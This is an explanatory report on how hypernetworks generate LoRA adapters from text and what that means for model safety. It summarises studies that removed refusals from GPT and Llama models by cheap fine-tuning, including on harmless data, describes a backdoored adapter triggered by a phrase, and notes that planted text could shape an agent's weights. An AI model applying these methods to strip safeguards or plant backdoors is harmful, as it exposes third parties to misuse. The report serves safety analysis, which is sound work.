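# Safety risks of model adapters generated from text descriptions

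## Adapters, refusals and who can change a model's weights

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. People who want to change that behaviour for one purpose without retraining the whole model usually use an adapter, a small file of extra numbers that software adds to the weights of an existing model, called the base model. Making an adapter has normally taken a dataset of examples, a training run and somebody who knows how to manage both. Researchers have now built systems that skip those steps for each new adapter. The user types a description of a task, and a second neural network produces the adapter. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes a single forward pass and little computation. Sakana AI, the company behind the work, said in its announcement that it aims to let non-technical users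 specialize models in plain language.

Many base models are trained to decline harmful requests, and this habit is stored in the same weights that an adapter changes. A user who types a sentence might therefore receive an adapter that weakens the habit, on purpose or by accident, or one that makes the model better at something harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) can already do both. Text-to-adapter systems may be new in that the user needs only a sentence instead of a dataset and a training run, and that there is no task-specific training data for someone else to inspect. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a system can remove a model's refusals, so much of the argument has to rely on evidence from related methods.

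### How a small file changes a large model

Nearly all the adapters at issue here use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + αBA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, and α sets how strongly the correction applies. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + αB(Ax). A reduces x to r numbers and B maps them to a full-size output, so the adapter's entire effect on the layer passes through those r numbers.

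A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size, holds 16,777,216 values. At rank 8, A and B hold 8 × 4,096 values each, 65,536 in all, or about 0.4% of the original. LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the change needed for a new task is low-rank even when the weights themselves are not. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288, so a small file can make a large difference to a model's behaviour.

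Papers use α differently. Hu and colleagues divide it by the rank, whereas *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate value for each layer. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies by a fixed α directly and notes that whoever runs the adapter has to set the scaling to match. Anyone inspecting an adapter therefore needs to know the scaling as well as the two matrices to tell how strong the change will be.

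Adapters are easy to distribute because they are small. For GPT-3, adapting only some of the attention matrices at rank 4 cut the stored file from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a hundred customized versions need about 354 GB in total instead of 35 TB. Adapters are also easy to swap. An operator can add BA to W, subtract it later to recover the original, and then add a different pair. The operator can also keep the adapter separate from W and compute its contribution separately, which lets one copy of the base model answer requests for many adapters at once. According to *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, KServe's guide to one such serving system, switching takes roughly 1 to 5 milliseconds per request.

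Hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters are already public on the Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing models, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 adapters for seven popular base models in November 2026. The median rank was 16, three quarters of the adapters changed all seven main matrices in each block of the model, and the median adapter file for an 8-billion-parameter model was 160 MiB. Each adapter is made for one base model, and using it on another may do nothing useful or have unintended effects.

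A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights, or the weight changes, of another network. *MoEGen* (2026) traces the idea to work by Ha and colleagues in 2016. The hypernetworks discussed here take text as input and output the matrices A and B. A hypernetwork must first be trained on many tasks or documents (meta-training), but this only has to be done once. Generating each adapter then takes one pass through the network, which took under a second in the *Doc-to-LoRA* experiments of Charakorn and colleagues. Until recently, the base models that received these adapters were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. In October 2026, Devine and colleagues reported generating adapters from documents for DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters.

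### Refusal sits in the same weights

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding them for declining, because training on a huge body of text alone does not make them refuse reliably. This later training stores refusal in the model's weights, not in a separate component. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) studied a technique that removes refusal by editing the weights directly, without fine-tuning, which could not work if refusal were stored elsewhere.

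The update W′ = W + αBA does not distinguish safety weights from other weights. An adapter for answering tax questions has the same form as one for suppressing refusals, and either can change matrices that help determine whether the model refuses a request. An adapter does not alter a filter that runs as a separate program and checks requests before they reach the model or answers after they leave it.

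Safety can also depend on an adapter. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", meaning that an operator could turn a standing safety instruction into an adapter instead of pasting it into every conversation. That would save computation, but it would also put the instruction in a file that somebody can swap out. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system in which each newly generated adapter replaces the previous one, so an instruction stays in effect only if the text used to generate the new adapter includes it again.

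### How researchers measure it

The basic measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Some papers give its complement, a safety rate, and papers on jailbreaking (using clever prompts to get a model past its safeguards) usually report an "attack success rate". The harmful-compliance rate depends heavily on choices that can't be seen from the number alone.

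Measured compliance depends partly on which requests are tested. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), compliance among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, ranged from 14.7% on trafficking to 85.7% on surveillance. Some test lists also include requests that are hardly harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled prohibited political activity and found only one clear violation of the policy in question.

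The number of attempts matters at least as much. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that used a best-of-392 success rate for one method and a single-attempt rate for its rival.

Evaluators then have to decide which answers count as compliance. Early studies searched for stock refusal phrases. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy because an answer can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector labelled under 1% of answers unsafe, while a model-based judge labelled around 21% unsafe. Phrase matching does not always err in the same direction, though. Young found that keyword counts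 did not undercount refusals on average but were off by a mean of 7 percentage points per model.

Most current work uses another language model as the judge. Mu compared six such judging methods with human labels on 400 answers. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attempts as successes. On a harder set that excluded outright refusals, the precision of JailbreakBench, a widely used judge, fell to 64.7%, so about a third of the successes it reported were actually failures. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 500 answers and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 false alarms opened with a refusal and went on to harmless related text, such as advice on prevention.

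Chouldechova and colleagues write down what these errors do to the result. If p is the true compliance rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, so the entire gap comes from the judge. Their paper covers attacks through prompts, not through weights or fine-tuning services, but the equation requires only a judge and a set of answers, so it also applies to adapters. An adapter can change how long or chatty a model's answers are, which may change the judge's error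 rates.

Judges can disagree on individual answers without changing the overall compliance rate much. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three alternative judges agreed with the main one on 85% to 91% of answers, yet the compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% whichever judge supplied the labels. Differences in judging could easily explain a five-point gap between two papers, but they are very unlikely to explain a jump from complying with a few percent of requests to complying with most of them.

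Refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of safety, because an adapter that damages a model's general ability could make it refuse less often yet leave it unable to give a useful harmful answer. For this reason, some judges, including StrongReject, also score how specific and convincing an answer is.

### Four settings

Whether an easy way to make new adapters is dangerous depends on who holds the model's weights and who can see what goes into them. The table describes four situations that cover most cases. In it, a fine-tuning API is a service that trains a provider's model on a customer's data without handing over the weights, and a host runs the model and decides which adapters it loads.

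| Setting | Attacker | Who could suffer harm | Who could apply a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person runs an open-weight model on their own machine | That person | Third parties | The developer of the model and the publisher of the hypernetwork, before release |
| 2. A customer uses a fine-tuning API | The customer | Third parties, and users of the customer's product | The provider |
| 3. A host generates adapters on request, or loads ones that users supply | A user of the service | Third parties, and possibly the host's other customers | The host |
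| 4. Someone downloads a stranger's adapter | Whoever published it | The downloader and the downloader's own users | The sharing site, the downloader, and any host in between |

The person at home is the hardest to stop, because user and host are the same and nobody else sees the sentence, the adapter or the answers. Sakana AI has released a version of its generator that runs locally with 7-billion-parameter models. But this person also has the most alternatives. Mu ran five of the six judges in the comparison above on an "uncensored" version of a 27-billion-parameter open model, so that they wouldn't refuse to read harmful material. Since a researcher can use such a model for routine measurement, a generated adapter that only removed refusals would add little here unless it also offered something else, such as quick specialization.

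A fine-tuning API customer never has direct access to the model's weights. The provider receives the training examples, runs the training, and can test the result and monitor how the customer uses it. Generated adapters matter in this setting only if the provider starts to accept adapter files or offers its own generator, which would make it a host as in setting 3. The API is still a useful comparison because a provider can learn a lot from a training dataset. With a generator, there may be only a sentence to review, which is quicker to check but gives the reviewer much less information.

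Hosts have the most to decide. A host that generates adapters sees the text description, the adapter and the model's later answers, while a host that loads users' adapter files sees only the adapter and the answers. Current serving software loads adapters well but mostly leaves operators to decide which ones to trust. The developers of vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, let operators enable the loading of adapters into a running server, but warn against doing so in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment". NVIDIA tells users of its Dynamo platform not to expose the equivalent interface to untrusted clients. Research has not filled this gap, as none of the 62 multi-adapter serving systems that Kliukovkin classified addresses whether or how to admit untrusted adapters.

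The text used to generate an adapter need not come from a user. In the system of Wen and colleagues, a supervisor model reads the record of an agent's failed attempt, including whatever the agent observed, and writes feedback. A hypernetwork turns that feedback into the agent's next adapter. In principle, someone who can plant text where an agent will read it might influence the agent's weights without having an account with the host. This risk is inferred from the system's design, not from a demonstrated attack.

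When a stranger's adapter is malicious, the victim is the person who loads it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes what the publisher and downloader can each do. The publisher controls the training data and the training, can test the adapter before release and writes its description, but cannot alter the base model or the downloader's other software. The downloader has the adapter's weights and can run any test, but does not know the training data or what to test for. The paper demonstrates a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Lelle trained an adapter to detect malicious prompts and added 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546. The adapter kept about 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs but failed to flag any malicious prompt that contained a particular phrase.

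Basic record-keeping on sharing sites is poor even without malice. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether 80 randomly chosen public adapters declared the right base model and changed its weights by a non-trivial amount, and six passed both checks. They add that an adapter could pass both and still carry a backdoor. In Kliukovkin's census, 1% of the adapters receive 30% of the downloads, so a single harmful one among these could reach many people.

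Generating adapters from text might help people who now download them, since they could describe the task and make their own instead of trusting a stranger's. But they would then be trusting whoever trained the hypernetwork, and one hypernetwork can produce any number of adapters.

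## How a text description becomes an adapter

*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) introduced Hypter, which uses a hypernetwork to turn task descriptions into the parameters of adapters, small modules inside a text-to-text model. The person who writes a description supplies only a small part of a generated adapter's content. The rest comes from meta-training, in which a hypernetwork's developers choose the tasks or documents it learns from and what it has to imitate.

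### Text-to-LoRA step by step

Text-to-LoRA starts from a sentence or two about a task. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, quotes a description for math word problems that begins "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning". A separate, ready-made model, gte-large-en-v1.5, converts the description into an embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The hypernetwork receives this list instead of the text.

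The embedding describes the task but does not specify which of the base model's many matrices to change. Text-to-LoRA therefore adds two learned codes, one for the type of matrix and one for the layer it sits in. The Korean blogger chanmuzi, whose notes cover both Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA, gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

(A, B) for matrix type m in layer l = H([f(t), E(m), E(l)])

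Here t is the description, f(t) is its embedding, E(m) and E(l) are the two codes, and the square brackets join the three lists end to end. H is the hypernetwork, a plain feed-forward network. It computes each pair of matrices separately, but software can run all the combinations of m and l as one batch, so a single pass produces the whole adapter. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the main base model in the experiments, the adapters change two attention matrices in each of 32 layers, which makes 64 pairs of A and B, or about 3.4 million numbers. *PRISP* (2026), a later paper on personalizing language models, shortens all this to H(t), a single function of the description that returns every pair at once.

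Most of the hypernetwork's parameters are in its output layer, so Sakana AI tried three sizes that differ in how much they output at a time. The largest has 55 million parameters and produces A and B together. The middle one has 34 million and produces one matrix at a time. The smallest has 5 million, about one and a half times as many as a single adapter, and produces one row of A or one column of B at a time.

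The developers meta-trained the system on 479 tasks from Super Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. Each task had 128 examples, for a total of about 61,000. The developers then tested the system on ten benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, giving it only a description of each. The table shows average accuracy as reported in *LoRA Adapters On Tap*. The comparison with separately trained adapters covers only eight of the benchmarks.

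| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| A plain prompt | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| The task description in the prompt | 60.6% | not given |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| An adapter from Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| A separate trained adapter for each benchmark | not given | 75.8% |

Generated adapters scored within two points of adapters trained specifically for the task, and seven points higher than putting the same description in the prompt. The description itself seems to contribute less than these figures suggest. A single adapter trained on all 479 tasks, which doesn't use the description, already provides 10.5 of the 11.9 points that Text-to-LoRA gains over a plain prompt. Fitting the adapter to the description added 1.4 points on average, or 2 points on the eight benchmarks. Most of the improvement probably comes from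 a general skill at this sort of task, which the hypernetwork learned in meta-training and builds into nearly every adapter.

In Sakana AI's tests, descriptions unrelated to the task gave lower scores, so the text does affect the result. But even random descriptions produce reasonable adapters, according to SourcePulse's *text-to-lora by SakanaAI*, a summary of the project's code repository. Nothing in the design checks whether a description makes sense, so a nonsensical one still yields a full set of matrices.

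The wording of a description can change both the accuracy of the adapted model and the method it uses. The Decoder reproduces an example in which Mistral-7B is given a school math problem about counting sheep. The base model got it wrong, and so did the model with an adapter generated from a generic description. Adapters generated from two precise descriptions both led to the right answer, but by different calculations. chanmuzi notes that one of these descriptions stressed mathematical reasoning and the other programming skill. This single example doesn't show how often wording has such an effect.

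### What the hypernetwork learns to imitate

Meta-training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong each generated adapter is. Developers have used three main kinds of loss, and the choice affects what a generator can do more than the details of its architecture do.

The most direct option is to reproduce existing adapters. Suppose somebody has already trained an adapter ΔW for each of many tasks. The loss is then the average distance between those adapters and the generated ones:

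loss = |ΔW − H(t)|

The base model never runs during this training. The hypernetwork learns to copy adapter files, regardless of what the adapters do. Sakana AI trained a version on nine adapters for well-known benchmarks and found that the copies matched the originals' scores. chanmuzi reports that the copies did better on two of the benchmarks, apparently because the originals had overfitted and imprecise copying reduced the overfitting.

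Copying works badly for new tasks. In a comparison of the two training methods for Text-to-LoRA, generators trained to copy averaged 61.8% on unseen benchmarks, while those trained on task answers averaged 66.3%. The likely reason is that adapters for similar tasks need not have similar weights, since separate training runs can arrive at the same behaviour by different routes. chanmuzi relates that the developers compared how similar two descriptions were with how similar the corresponding adapters' weights were, and found a correlation of almost zero. A hypernetwork that learns from such a library has no smooth pattern to extend to a new description. (The same fact should worry anyone who hopes to recognize an adapter's purpose by comparing its weights with those of known adapters.)

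The supervised objective ignores existing adapters and looks at answers. The developers add the generated adapter to the base model, give it an input x from the task, and measure how much probability it assigns to the correct answer y:

loss = −log p_{θ+H(t)}(y | x)

The symbol θ is the base model's weights, which stay fixed. Training sends the error back through the base model but changes only the hypernetwork, which learns to produce adapters that make the model's answers match those in the dataset. All the benchmark results in the table above come from the version trained this way. Since many different adapters can give the same answers, the hypernetwork can produce similar weights for similar tasks, which probably helps it with new ones. Its scores on unseen benchmarks generally rose as Sakana AI added training tasks, although the smallest version's scores fell slightly when it was trained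 on all 479.

Context distillation takes its target from the base model itself. Doc-to-LoRA uses this objective:

loss = KL(p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x))

Here c is a text, such as a document, and x is a question. The left side is the base model with the text in its prompt, and the right side is the same model without the text but with the adapter that the hypernetwork generated from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The hypernetwork therefore learns to generate an adapter that should make the model respond as though the text were still in its prompt.

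Ordinary context distillation does this for one text at a time, with a new training run for each. Charakorn and colleagues train one hypernetwork across about 3.2 million texts. For most of these texts, a 12-billion-parameter model wrote ten questions, and the base model answered each one with the text in its context. The developers kept the 16 highest-scoring candidates for each token (roughly a word) of every answer, so the hypernetwork could learn from the base model's scores for the alternatives as well as from the token it produced. In a comparison of versions trained halfway, replacing this objective with ordinary next-token prediction lowered the normalized score on the SQuAD reading test from 0.819 to 0.763.

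Supervised training can improve a model more than a prompt would, because the training answers come from outside the model. Text-to-LoRA, for example, outperformed putting the description in the prompt. Context distillation aims only to match the prompted model, so the base model's habits should carry over too, including, presumably, its refusals.

A test on Mistral-7B provides some evidence for this. The base model with the passage in its prompt gave long answers that contained most of the correct words (recall of 0.919) among many others (precision of 0.443). Doc-to-LoRA's adapters kept nearly the same balance, with recall of 0.835 and precision of 0.447. Generative Adapter, an earlier system trained on reference answers, gave much shorter answers, with lower recall (0.643) and higher precision (0.652). The two systems also differ in other ways, so the training objective may not explain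 all of the difference.

### Reading a whole document

Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* pairs Doc-to-LoRA, which gives a model new information, with Text-to-LoRA, which adapts it to new tasks. A single embedding is enough to identify a type of task but loses most of a document's details, so Doc-to-LoRA processes the document with the base model instead of a separate embedding model.

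As the base model processes the document, each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers representing each token in its context. The hypernetwork uses the activations entering a layer to produce that layer's adapter. It has a fixed number of learned queries, one for each unit of rank. Each query computes a weighted mixture of the activations from all the tokens, and an output layer turns the mixture into one row of A and one column of B. Because the number of queries is fixed, the adapter's size doesn't depend on the length of the text. In the main experiments, the hypernetwork had 309 million parameters and produced rank-8 adapters for one matrix in each layer.

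For longer documents, Doc-to-LoRA cuts the text into K chunks and generates a small adapter for each. It then stacks the A matrices on top of one another and sets the B matrices side by side. Multiplying the two large matrices gives

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

so joining the chunks by rank amounts to adding up their separate corrections. With chunks of 8,000 tokens at rank 8, a document of 32,000 tokens becomes an adapter of rank 32. The hypernetwork handles each chunk without the others, so if an answer depends on facts from two chunks, the base model has to connect them when it responds.

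Charakorn and colleagues first tested this by hiding a four-digit number in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The base model, Gemma 2 2B, can read about 8,000 tokens, and its accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. With a generated adapter and no text in the prompt, it still recalled the number almost perfectly at 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. However, the test was easy because the developers trained a special version for it on the correct answers, always with the same question they later used in the test. The result shows that chunked adapters can hold a fact from a text longer than the base model can read, but not that they hold the rest of the text.

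Ordinary reading tests give a better idea of how much of a passage's information reaches the adapted model. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a short passage, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the base model's score with the passage in its prompt. The figure was about 91% on ROPES, which requires applying background knowledge, and about 66% on DROP, which requires counting and comparing. Some of the meta-training data came from these benchmarks, but a version trained without that data did about as well on SQuAD and ROPES and worse on DROP.

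Results on long documents varied more. The adapted model kept about 86% of the in-prompt score on the 2WikiMultihopQA benchmark, but only 48% on MultiFieldQA and 53% on QASPER, which asks about scientific papers. These documents were up to 32,000 tokens long, whereas the longest in training had 2,344.

An adapter generated from a harmless text can also make a model worse at answering unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues generated one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then tested the model on SQuAD questions without the passages. The model scored 0.096 with the adapter, compared with 0.201 for the base model with the sentence in its prompt and 0.211 after ordinary context distillation on the same sentence. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to generate adapters suited only to questions about the text, because every question in its training was about the text.

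It is less clear whether Doc-to-LoRA can carry instructions as well as facts. Its developers tested this by putting the question in the adapter and the passage in the prompt, the reverse of the training setup. The model's answers contained 59% of the correct words, compared with 19% for a base model that had the question but no passage. However, precision was only 4%, and a model that repeated much of the passage would also score well on recall. A base model with the passage but no question would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the printed examples do answer the hidden question, so the adapter conveyed at least part of it.

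The input can also be an image. When the developers used a model that handles both images and text to read the input, the adapters let a text-only Gemma model sort photographs into ten classes with 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Neither the hypernetwork nor the text-only model had been trained on images. A reviewer who reads only written descriptions could miss such an input.

### What later designs changed

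Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, argue that earlier hypernetworks force the text through too narrow a channel and generate each part of the adapter with too little information about the rest. Their system adds a row of blank "memory" tokens to the end of the text. The base model, with a permanent adapter of its own, fills these in as it reads. The number of memory tokens M depends on the size of the adapter:

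M = ⌈rD / d⌉

SHINE uses M memory tokens per layer, where M is at least rD/d so that the memory holds at least as many numbers as the adapter. Here r is the adapter's rank, D is the sum of the input and output widths of all the adapted matrices in a layer, and d is the width of the model's activations. For Qwen3-8B at rank 8, M is 148. A small second network then exchanges information among the memory tokens of all layers before it outputs the matrices, so the adapter for an early layer can also depend on activations from later layers. In Doc-to-LoRA, it depends only on activations from below that layer.

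SHINE is trained in a similar way to a language model. In pretraining, on 6 billion tokens, the hypernetwork turns a passage into an adapter, and the base model must reproduce the passage from the adapter alone. In a harder version, the hypernetwork doesn't see the last 10% to 30% of the passage, but the model must still produce it. Supervised training on questions and answers then teaches the system to use the stored information. Both stages use the supervised objective, and in pretraining the target is the passage itself.

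On SQuAD, SHINE scored 63.6, compared with 86.8 with the passage in the prompt and 22.0 with no passage. Generative Adapter scored higher on SQuAD, at 70.3, but lower on most of the other benchmarks. On two-step questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, SHINE scored 60.2, compared with 48.7 with the text in the prompt. It could exceed the prompted model because it learned from reference answers instead of copying that model. Long texts remained difficult. A variant trained on up to 18,000 tokens scored 32.7 on the long version of HotpotQA, compared with 27.0 with no text and 55.9 with the text in the prompt.

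Liu and colleagues also found that performance kept improving with larger base models, deeper hypernetworks and higher ranks, so the design would probably score higher with more computing power. *Parametric Skills* (2026) builds on SHINE's pretraining, adding three further stages to turn written descriptions of skills into adapters.

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate adapters that make a small model useful for one narrow job, such as picking out urgent messages or repairing badly formatted data. An off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter model first rewrites the user's description and adds a few examples. Another model of the same size, called the compiler, reads the original and rewritten descriptions and generates an adapter for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. That small model then does the job on the user's own computer, with the rewritten description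 in its prompt.

The compiler does not produce the matrices number by number. For each type of matrix, the system stores 64 versions of A and 64 of B, all learned in meta-training, and the compiler decides how to mix them:

A = a₁A₁ + … + a₆₄A₆₄ and B = b₁B₁ + … + b₆₄B₆₄

An adapter contains about 38.5 million numbers, but the compiler sets only the roughly 25,000 mixing weights used to blend a shared set of components into each adapter. No description can produce a change that blending these components can't produce. Several more flexible designs did no better in the developers' tests.

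OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote all 10 million examples in the training dataset, FuzzyBench, including the descriptions and answers. On descriptions held back from training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 9.84% of the time with a prompt alone and 73.78% of the time with a generated adapter and the rewritten description. Qwen3-32B, which is about fifty times larger, scored 68.70% with a prompt. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, reached 54% when the developers trained a compiler for it. Much of this ability must come from GPT-5.2's answers through meta-training, since neither the small model nor a short description contains it.

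vSFT generates a new adapter after each failed attempt by an agent. Besides the supervisor model's feedback, Wen and colleagues give the hypernetwork the agent's system prompt and some worked examples. To train the hypernetwork, they first ran agents with all this text in the prompt and kept only the attempts that succeeded. The loss is the supervised one, applied to each action a in a successful attempt:

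loss = −log p_{θ+H(c)}(a | task and history so far)

As in context distillation, the actions come from a prompted model, but the developers discard the failed attempts, so the adapter learns from better-than-average examples of that model's behavior. This may help explain why the same kind of feedback worked better when trained into the weights than when kept in the prompt. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, vSFT beat Reflexion, which keeps the feedback in the prompt, by 13.9% in success rate on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and by 18.2% on simulated online shopping (WebShop). It also beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, by 8.7% and 4.8%, respectively.

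Wen and colleagues observe that agents often fail to follow advice in their prompts, whether the advice is good or bad. If adapters make a model follow instructions more reliably, they would presumably do so for bad instructions too, though the experiments did not test this. The effects can also last. The developers merged adapters from individual tasks into one lasting change, which improved the agent on new tasks.

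### Limits in practice

A hypernetwork works only for the base model it was built for, because its outputs have to fit that model's matrices and it has learned what changes to that model's weights do. Charakorn and colleagues state that Doc-to-LoRA needs retraining for every new base model, and they trained separate versions for Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. Retraining does not guarantee the same quality. On Mistral-7B, none of the methods they tried for putting long documents into weights did much better than having no document, and they offer no explanation. Anyone who wants to generate adapters for a model therefore needs either an existing hypernetwork for it or the means to meta-train one, which took five days on eight high-end GPUs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

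The accuracy figures also come from small base models, with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters. SHINE improves with size, which suggests that generation could work well on much larger models, such as the DeepSeek model that Devine and colleagues used, but the results for Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA do not establish this.

Adapter quality also falls when a request differs from the meta-training data. The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA works best when a new task resembles its training tasks, and that it trails purpose-trained adapters on complex, unfamiliar tasks. When Charakorn and colleagues gave it passages instead of task descriptions, it could not store the passages' contents effectively because it had not been trained to do so.

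Program-as-Weights reports the clearest measurement with real users. Its generated adapters were 50.68% accurate on 1,618 descriptions that users submitted, down from 73.78% on FuzzyBench. Part of the drop must come from harder or vaguer requests, since Qwen3-32B, a larger model used with a prompt, also fell from 68.70% to 51.85%. But the adapters lost 23 points and the larger model lost 17, so the adapters went from five points ahead to about one point behind.

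## What fine-tuning has done to safeguards

The added risk from generated adapters depends partly on how cheap and easy it already is to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning. In 2023, researchers removed most of a model's refusals for between $0.20 and $245. By 2026, fine-tuning could do the same to newer commercial models, using training data that contained nothing harmful.

### The first demonstrations

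In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, accessed through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They then tested the models on 330 new requests from 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. A GPT-4 judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

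Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, also used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained LoRA adapters on a single GPU, so their result is the closest benchmark for a generated adapter.

| Study | Model | Harmful training examples | Cost | Compliance before | Compliance after |
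|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | not given | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | not given | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | not given | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | not published | under $200 | 5% | 99.4% |

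These rates come from different tests. Zhan and colleagues used only 59 requests, had one author label the answers, and counted partly harmful answers. Lermen and colleagues measured refusals, so their 99.4% includes every answer that wasn't a refusal, even if it was useless. Still, using a different judge wouldn't account for changes this large.

The models also kept their abilities after fine-tuning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4's score went from 0.820 to 0.813, and the Llama model's went from 0.62 to 0.63.

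Zhan and colleagues estimated that they spent about $180 on writing the requests and generating and filtering the answers, and about $63 on training. A text-to-adapter system would save its user both costs, but they soon fell anyway. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports using standard fine-tuning methods to remove the safety training of Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and of the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The result fits in an adapter of less than 100 MB that anyone can add to their own copy of the model. Downloading such a file requires no training and is at least as easy as typing a description into a generator.

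### Safety loss from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also trained their two models on ordinary public datasets that people use to improve instruction-following. One pass through the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-compliance rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised them from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. Refusals weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. A safety test that left out these categories could miss much of this weakening.

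Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards much more with other data or another model. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on harmless datasets raised GPT-4's mean harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 on the same five-point scale. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only to 2.47, although the two studies used different test requests.

The newest of these API tests, from April 2026, deliberately used harmless data. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) trained four OpenAI models on ten examples each, the minimum that OpenAI accepts. They used preference training, in which each example shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. They then gave each model 300 harmful requests, five times each. The starting rates below are calculated from the increases they report.

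| Model | Training cost | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1.70 | 11.9% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.70 | 6.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.30 | 9.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 | 5.9% | 81.7% |

On open-weight models, where no minimum applies, a single harmless example could be enough for a substantial rise.

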